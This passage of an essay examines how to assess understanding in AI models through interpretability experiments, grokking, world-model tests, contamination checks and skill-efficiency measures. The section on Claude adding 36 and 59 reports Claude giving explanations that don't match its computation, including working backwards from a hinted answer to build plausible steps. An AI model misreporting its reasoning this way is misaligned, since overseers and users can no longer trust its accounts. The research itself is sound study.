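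The researchers also swapped the answers, to check whether the "ant" direction simply contains some of the "6" direction. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before computing the number of legs.

In a further experiment with 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a separate probe for the unspoken middle step and split its direction into two parts. The part made up of word directions accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the word directions at their original values. So most of what the probe had picked up had little direct influence on the answer.

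The same representation can also matter for one task and not for another. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a question about the passage. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was equally detectable in the model's internals in all these cases. An assessor therefore has to test use separately for each kind of question, such as what Sally thinks and what she will do.

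Gurnee and colleagues also used ablation, removing the ten strongest word directions at each token but keeping those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed scores on sentiment classification and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

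In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in the model's internal representations, then asked several questions about it. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions used for number words may not closely match what the model uses. The researchers describe their method as approximate and incomplete, partly because it finds only concepts that have a single token.

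Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are closed, but *J-Space*, a post on the website Hugging Face, applies the method to a small example on an open model. The work's title refers to a theory of how information becomes available for report and reasoning in the human brain. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, questioned one of the researchers over several rounds before publication. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response.

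### Several explanations for the same results

Even a perfect success rate may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR (1 if its two inputs differ). There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler gates, including these two:

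(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both give the right output for every input, but only the first works out whether A and B are both 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and they could read the units of each circuit as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network where swaps would always have the predicted effect. Both procedures passed, in 159 different placements. So even when every swap had the predicted effect, the researchers could not tell which procedure the network followed or where.

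The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Networks that had to compute several gates at once allowed fewer explanations. This is mildly encouraging, because a language model does many things with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

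One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. It may be enough that it predicts what the model will do and lets us control it. This is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes. Someone assessing understanding may not need a unique explanation either, but she does need every explanation that passes the tests to include a separate record of Sally's belief. If some of them leave it out, as the second formula leaves out "A AND B", the swaps haven't shown that the model keeps such a record.

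### Mappings that fit anything

The researcher also has to choose a mapping between activations and the variables of her hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any procedure that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions, chiefly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some setting of each layer can produce any output. Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the procedure's answer, and select new activations that produce this answer, so the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

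This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complicated mapping, swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The researchers measured this on examples they hadn't used to fit the mapping, so the result wasn't just due to memorising the swaps.

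Linear mappings, which can only rotate the activations, scored almost perfectly only in a model that had learned the task. Using only linear mappings therefore avoids the problem, but it assumes that the model stores the information linearly, and there is good evidence that models don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a mapping to allow. The Othello probes with an extra layer showed that probing has the same difficulty.

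The objection is weaker against the lookback study. Its main swaps copied whole sets of activations from one run to another without a fitted mapping, and its narrower swaps used linear directions. Gurnee and colleagues also used linear directions, which they computed from general text without fitting them to the answers they wanted to change.

### States the network never enters

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no story would produce. If an assessor replaces only the direction for what Sally saw, the remaining activations may still indicate that she was outside. The later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their response may not show how they normally work.

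Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can activate "dormant pathways", connections that are idle in normal use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found in this way still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because an explanation that relies on a dormant pathway could help researchers steer the model even if it poorly describes how the model answers the Sally story without intervention.

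Copying whole activations from one run into another reduces the risk of putting the model in an unrealistic state, because the copied activations did occur together in a real run, though never with the rest of the new story. Holding a feature at ten times its maximum increases that risk. An assessor can repeat an intervention at several strengths, and should be suspicious if it has no effect until the change is far larger than any difference in activations between ordinary stories.

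### From one template to the next

Researchers favour stories in which they can change one fact without changing anything else, which excludes most of what people write about each other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of a single task can share few connections, and that a circuit found on one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. The paper proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. An assessor who has found where the model represents Sally's belief in stories about marbles could start more simply, by checking whether swapping the same activations also changes what the model says about Sam and the popcorn.

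## Judging whether a mechanism amounts to understanding

An assessor who has traced a mechanism and confirmed that the model uses it still has to decide whether it amounts to understanding. Addition is a good first case because everyone agrees on the right answers and researchers have worked out in some detail how several networks reach them.

### Three ways to add

The simplest way for a model to add two numbers is to look up the answer in a stored table. There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, and a model with billions of weights might have room for many of the answers. But a table, like LOOK-UP, can't give the answer to a sum it doesn't contain.

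Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something between a table and a general procedure in four language models, including two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used interventions to find which parts mattered. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons (single units of the network, each with one activation) in each of the later layers accounted for most of the calculation. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even.

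Each rule favours the right answer only slightly, but their effects add up. Suppose we add two invented neurons to the one for 150 to 180, one favouring numbers ending in 8 and the other favouring numbers from 140 to 165. Many numbers get support from one or two of these neurons, but only 158 gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons by the type of rule they followed, then switched off the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on problems to which that rule applied, more than on other problems. We would expect a partial fall like this if several rules support each answer. The sorting was lenient, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covers. But switching off the neurons that should matter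 for a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of others.

The smaller Llama made mistakes even when plenty of rules applied. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a general procedure in a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3.

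To add this way, we can give each number an angle of 30° per hour, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

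For 7 and 8, the cosine is (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0, and the sine is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, the cosine of the difference between the total angle and the angle of *c*. The right answer scores 1 because the difference is zero, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score only slightly less, at 0.87. To widen the gap, the network repeats the calculation with other angles per hour and adds the scores. The table shows what happens with a second angle of 150° per hour.

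| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **3** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

No other answer now scores more than 1. The actual network worked on a clock with 113 hours and used five angles. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and got nearly all the others right. Its predictions became much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five angles from its output, but its average penalty fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else.

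*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that outputs the answer as an image. But other networks that add correctly may not use them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms for the same task.

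### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path works out its last digit. Part of this mechanism is a small table of stored answers. According to an online review of the underlying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

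Two partial rules like these can make a complete method. If the rough path narrows the answer to any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5. Adding the last digits takes a table of a hundred entries, which works for numbers of any length. So whether Claude has a general procedure depends mainly on whether its rough estimates remain good enough for numbers it has rarely seen, not on whether we call the parts "heuristics".

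When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying a 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to learn to add without such guidance. The mismatch between its explanation and its actual method matters because both Turing's oral examination and Bieger and Thórisson's tests use explanations as evidence of understanding. Claude's answer shows that it can explain carrying, but not that it used carrying to get 95.

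Claude's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes matches its internal computation. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead to that answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one. People also misreport how they reach their answers, and we don't conclude from this alone that they don't understand addition.

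### When memorising gives way to calculating

The network that learned modular addition did not start with a general procedure. It quickly got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, and its score on new sums rose sharply only much later. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

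Nanda and colleagues knew which five angles the finished network would use, so they could see what was happening inside it before its scores changed. At each stage of training, they removed those angles and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. If it had only memorised the sums, removing them would hardly affect its performance.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Training sums | New sums |
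|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises answers | Quickly all right | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Gradually builds the trigonometric procedure | All right | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Discards the memorised answers | All right | Nearly all right by the end |

So the jump in the score came after the network had built the procedure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers, which hampers the procedure until they are gone. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, removes them because the procedure needs less weight than thousands of separate answers do.

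Grokking shows how little an assessor may learn from a score alone. If she tested the network only on sums it had trained on, it would get full marks both after 2,000 passes, when it relied largely on memory, and after 20,000, when it calculated. She could distinguish the two by testing it on new sums. But if she tested it on new sums after 9,000 passes, she might conclude that it had learned nothing general, although the procedure was largely in place.

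It isn't clear how often large language models go through anything like grokking. The small networks didn't grok without weight decay or something like it, and with enough training data their scores on the sums they had trained on and on new sums improved together. Nikankin and colleagues found no such switch in Pythia, a language model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. Its rules of thumb accumulated gradually, and the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already relied mostly on them. Grokking shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a procedure, but an assessor has to check whether a particular model has done so for a particular task.

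### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these fit neither the view that language models understand nothing nor the view that they understand as people do. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

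Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The evidence for it comes from features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Similarly, a feature for eyes responds to the word for them in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to computer code that draws them.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts. In a simplified picture, one strong weight links the feature for the bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco. That single link works for every description that activates the bridge feature, whereas a lookup table would need an entry for every way of asking where the bridge is. A model can also combine facts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model,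 the answer changed to "Sacramento". Beckmann and Queloz also include tracking a changing situation in this tier, and the Othello network's record of the board seems a natural example.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that connects them, as the trigonometric procedure does for 12,769 sums. The evidence for this tier is harder to extend to large models. Modular addition is a clear case, but the network was tiny and had a single task. When Nikankin and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to language models, they found partial rules.

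Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model that reaches a higher tier keeps its cruder mechanisms. One model can use memorised phrases, shortcuts and sophisticated circuits in parallel. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task, instead of how much language models understand in general.

Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about a person, and that a feature for familiar names switches this refusal off. When the researchers turned the feature on for "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, Claude answered that he plays chess. The same can happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. So a model may have well-connected facts about the basketball player Michael Jordan and still rely only on a name's familiarity to determine whether it has enough information to answer. Similarly,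 it might track Sally's belief in a short story but rely on key words in a long one.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Some researchers think the question of understanding comes down to whether a system has an internal model of the relevant part of the world. The best-known test case is Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on routes between places in Manhattan where real taxi trips started and ended. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west. The networks never saw a map, which would have had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks through the streets. (There was also one trained on slightly varied shortest routes, which did about as badly as the shortest-route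 network on the stricter tests.)

When the shortest-route network gave directions between pairs of places it hadn't seen together, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. Both networks predicted legal turns almost every time, and probes of each could usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached.

Legal moves are weaker evidence than they seem, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random will make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time without keeping any record of the board.

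They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, any directions that can follow one can also follow the other, so a network with an accurate map should treat the two routes alike. They also forced the networks to take random detours and checked whether the trips remained valid.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
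|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

Finally, they drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

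Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They found a direction in the activations for nearly every intersection and recovered 89 per cent of the street connections they tested. Two of the three also proposed the three tiers, so this isn't an independent test of that framework.

They also checked whether the network uses this map. In each of 200 cases, they started with a taxi one turn from its destination and edited the network's activations to encode a different intersection, also one turn from the destination but requiring a different turn. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of cases. When they made the edit using the activation direction for a random intersection instead, the network chose that turn in only 8 per cent.

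The network could have a good map and still have produced routes that imply a bad one because, according to Beckmann and colleagues, it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so when the signal for the taxi's position is weak, the direction for another intersection can become more active. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. This happens mostly late in long trips when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. Vafa and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because their random errors didn't follow this pattern. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already restricted its test trips to the training range, so that poor long-distance planning wouldn't be mistaken for a faulty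 map.

The explanation is good but incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In the hardest detour test, however, success rose from 63.1 to only 71.9 per cent.

Their analysis also supports Vafa and colleagues about the shortest-route network. Probes of this network could recover less than a quarter of the street connections and reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections, compared with over 99 per cent of intersections in the random-walk network. Yet the shortest-route network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

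So a network can have a good map or give good directions without doing both. The random-walk network has a faithful map, which may be enough for understanding on a model-based account. But it fails more than a third of the hardest detours, so on an ability-based account it only partly understands how to get around. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking separately how well a network represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and chooses where to go, because it can be good at one of these and bad at another.

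### What to ask of a mechanism

These studies suggest four criteria. The first two, which Beckmann and colleagues take from philosophers, are that a representation should preserve the structure of what it represents and that the system should use that structure to produce its behaviour. The third is generality, and grokking shows why it matters. The fourth is coherence, which Vafa and colleagues test by comparing routes. The criteria might apply to the Sally example as follows.

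| Criterion | What the assessor would check |
|---|---|
| Preserves structure | The model has separate records of Sally's belief, Anne's belief and the facts, each linked to the right person and place |
| Causally used | Changing the record of Sally's belief changes the prediction about Sally and leaves the one about Anne alone |
| General | The same mechanism works for new characters, objects and plots |
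| Coherent | The model makes the same predictions whether Sally put the marble in the basket herself or a friend told her it was there |

Coherence is the easiest of these to overlook, because a model without it can still answer every ordinary test question correctly. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

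None of the criteria has an agreed threshold. Nobody has shown that recovering 89 per cent of the streets is enough, or that 80 per cent would be too few. Meeting all four criteria also doesn't justify a claim about a broader subject than the one the mechanism handles. The trigonometric network does very well on all of them, but it would be odd to say that it understands addition, because it cannot represent the number 113 and has never counted anything. At most, it understands sums on a 113-hour clock, much as EQUATION may understand only how things fall in a vacuum.

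### Rules of thumb, unfamiliar methods and experience

These criteria may be too strict, because people often use rules of thumb. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may add 60 and take away 1, and notice a mistake because an even number plus an odd one can't be even. We still say that she understands addition, partly because she can fall back on a general method when the shortcuts fail. A language model may be able to do the same by writing out its working. Nikankin and colleagues required their models to answer in the next token, so their results don't show what a model does when it can write out the steps first. They also point out that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides the digits that the school method needs.

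The criteria also shouldn't require a model to work as people do. No school teaches addition with cosines, but the method is exact, and rejecting it only because it is unfamiliar would repeat the chauvinism that Block warned about in the case of the Martians. Unfamiliar methods are hard to recognise, though. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of rule by looking for patterns that made sense to them, and 9 per cent of the important neurons fitted none. Researchers could miss a general procedure because they don't recognise its patterns, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one. An unfamiliar mechanism may also fail in ways that a tester wouldn't think to check. For example, a driver with a good map doesn't usually get lost because she has been driving for a long time and still has far to go, so a tester might not check whether a model does.

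Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks that understanding requires experience or contact with the world. The taxi networks, for instance, had no direct contact with streets. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related worry, that an internal state can't be a concept unless it can be applied wrongly. They cite the argument that training makes this possible, because it preserves states that help the model predict and so gives them a function they can fail to perform. But a state can have such a function in a system that has never perceived what the state represents. If understanding requires contact with the world, the relevant evidence is a system's history and its sensors, and if it requires experience, no circuit will be enough to establish it.

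## Telling learned abilities from programmed and memorised ones

Even an assessor who doesn't think a model's history is part of understanding has a reason to investigate it, because how the model came to give one answer affects which other questions it will get right. A right answer about Sally can have at least four origins.

| Origin of the answer | What it might look like | Main check |
|---|---|---|
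| A rule the developers wrote | The harness outputs the first container named in the story | Read the code and instructions, then run the model without them |
| An item memorised in training | The model has seen this story with its answer | Search the training data, and change the story |
| A procedure learned in training | The model keeps track of who saw what in any story | Follow saved copies of the model through training, and trace its answers to training documents |
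| Something worked out during the test | The stories take place in a world with strange rules about who can see what, and the model discovers them from feedback on earlier answers | Erase what the model has recorded during the test and see whether it still does well |

Many answers have more than one origin. A model that discovers a strange rule during a test uses procedures it learned in training, and may keep its notes in a file that a programmer set up.

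### Reading what the developers wrote

Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, ELIZA, is a clear case of a programmed ability. One of its rules looks for the words "I am" and puts whatever follows them after "How long have you been". The rule turns "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" and handles "I am a teapot" the same way. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it contains nothing about unhappiness.

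A hand-coded chess program is just as easy to classify but much more capable. The programmers of Stockfish 8 wrote functions that score a position for king safety, piece mobility and so on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) cites Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a system made up entirely of knowledge people put into it. He also imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle and writes a program to do it. The program will pass, but he thinks the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

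Some rules written by people work much more widely than others. ELIZA's rule soon produces nonsense, while Deep Blue could play chess from any legal position. An assessor who finds such a rule therefore also has to read it to judge how widely it works.

With a modern system, a tester should read the harness, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tools it can call and any stored notes. The instructions might include a worked false-belief story. A cruder check is to replace the model with an untrained copy, which would output gibberish. If the system still answers "basket" to the false-belief question, the answer came from the harness.

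*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a harness that would fail this check completely. The foundation's benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions. The harness scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from people, and it doesn't need a model. The foundation released it to show why scores on the public games are worthless as evidence of general ability.

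Other cases are less obvious. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses meant to work for any of the games, but showed them only three. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one of these. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. So the model could read the screen and carry out a good strategy when it had one, but the strategy probably came in large part from the people who designed the harness.

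### Looking for the test in the training data

Assessors can check for contamination directly by searching the training data for the test. A program can look for any run of, say, 13 words that appears in both. If it finds 20 of the test's 40 stories, the assessor can compare the model's scores on those 20 with its scores on the rest. Much higher scores on the 20 suggest memorisation. Famous stories may also be easier, though, so it helps to know how people or other models do on the same two groups.

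This kind of search can flag harmless stock phrases. It also misses translations and reworded copies, and may miss an answer key posted separately from the questions, so a search that finds nothing is only moderately reassuring.

Most assessors can't search the training data. They can use items written after the model's training ended, as Kosinski did, or give the model the first half of a published item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Another method uses the order of the items. Suppose a benchmark always lists its 40 stories in the same arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, except by chance. The assessor adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the text in the published order, then does the same for 99 random orders. Without exposure, the published order has a one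 in 100 chance of scoring highest. The test can show that a model was trained on the list, but not that it has memorised the answers.

Sometimes a model's output shows that it was exposed to a benchmark in training. The foundation's earlier benchmarks used puzzles made of coloured grids, which it gave to models as grids of numbers. While Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving one, its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours, but the prompt didn't mention them or the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. That seems right, but Gemini could have learned the colours from the many puzzles the foundation had published in the same format, so this doesn't show that it had memorised the private puzzles on which the foundation scored it.

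A model can also get a great deal of practice without seeing a test item. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. A search of the training data would not find the private puzzles, but almost all of them would closely resemble puzzles the model had practised on. It is then hard to say whether the model has memorised cases or learned a procedure. The best check is a puzzle that follows a different pattern from all the public ones, and the foundation now recommends making private test sets this way.

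### How AlphaZero acquired chess concepts

If developers save copies of a model during training, researchers can find out when an ability appeared. A clear example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with random weights and never saw a human game. Unlike Stockfish's programmers, AlphaZero's did not write a function for king safety, so if its network represents anything like king safety, it must have acquired that in training.

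(People did program other parts of AlphaZero. They wrote the rules of the game, the format in which the network receives the board, and the search procedure that uses the network to explore possible moves.)

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search. They used Stockfish 8's hand-written functions to define human chess concepts and added 116 of their own, such as whether a position contains a fork, in which one piece attacks two others. They used probes to measure how well each layer's activations predicted each concept in copies of the network saved during a million steps of training. The positions came from 100,000 human games.

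For comparison, the researchers ran the same probes on the network's raw input, which showed what information was available before the network processed it. As a control, they also trained probes to predict random numbers.

Probes could recover the number of pieces each player had from the input and from every layer at every stage of training, so the network did not have to learn this information. They could recover the difference between the two players' material only after training, which shows that the network learned it.

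Stockfish's overall score for a position took longer. The researchers measured success by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's score, *r*² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. In copies from 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after the tenth of the network's 20 layers. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when the network's preferred moves were also changing quickly. A second training run, from a new start, gave very similar results.

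McGrath and colleagues also examined how well human concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the material on the board mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

Sometimes the learned and programmed versions of a concept differed. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search handles them. AlphaZero's search works differently, so its network has to look ahead a little.

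This study rules out copying from people, and for many concepts it also rules out programming. It is less conclusive about what the network had learned, because probes can detect things that merely correlate with a concept. McGrath and colleagues considered interventions but found no obvious way to do them, because changing one chess concept usually changes several others. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later found features in AlphaZero's games that human games don't contain, so those features can't have come from human players either. Four leading grandmasters studied examples of them as part of that work.

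Copies of a language model saved during training can show when an ability appeared, and in small networks such copies have shown calculation replacing memorised answers. But a language model learns from human-written text, which includes both answers and explanations of how to get them, and knowing when an ability appeared doesn't show which of these the model learned it from.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

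To find out, researchers can estimate which training documents made an answer more probable. The obvious method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changed, but this would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without any retraining:

influence of document *d* ≈ **g**(answer) · *H*⁻¹**g**(*d*).

Here **g**(answer) lists how much the log-probability of the answer changes with each of the model's weights, and **g**(*d*) does the same for the text of the document. Training on *d* changes the weights, and the formula estimates whether that change makes the answer more or less likely. The matrix *H* describes how the training penalty curves as the weights change. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

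In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from their training data. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematical questions, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to solve such questions with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had drawn on procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to do something.

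This is good evidence that the models weren't simply retrieving answers to the mathematical questions. It isn't proof, because the researchers searched only a sample of the training data and the missing answers could have been in the rest. It also doesn't show that the models learned the methods in those documents. A model trained on many explanations of how to find a slope could still learn rules of thumb instead, as the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied seem to have done with arithmetic.

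Few people can do work of this kind. Many models that people call "open" have public weights but not a public history.

| Check | Public weights, private history | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the harness | Yes, if the assessor writes her own | Usually not |
| Compare with an untrained copy | Yes | No |
| Test new or altered items | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the published order with random orders | Yes | Only if the company reveals token probabilities |
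| Follow saved copies through training | No | No |
| Search the training data | No | No |
| Trace answers to documents | No | No |

The companies can do everything in the table. Outsiders usually have to rely on what a developer discloses to find out whether a leading model was trained on a particular kind of test.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that a score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data.

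To show how far data alone can go, he describes a program with a table of situations and an action stored for each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its action. This is a very weak form of generalisation, but with unlimited examples it would be enough to master any video game. OpenAI Five, a real system, learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. It played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

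Chollet therefore proposes to judge a system by how efficiently it acquires a skill, given what it started with and how much it practised. In simplified form, a single task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience).

He defines the last three quantities using the shortest program that could do the task well enough. Built-in knowledge is the share of that program that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that handles all the training cases. The full measure averages this over many tasks and possible courses of training, and gives more weight to the tasks we care about.

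Suppose two systems reach the same skill, 0.8 out of 1, at a new game. Developers gave the first almost everything it needed, while the second had to find out most of it. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.04 |
| Second system | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.50 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

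The second system scores about 19 times as high, although a leaderboard would show a tie.

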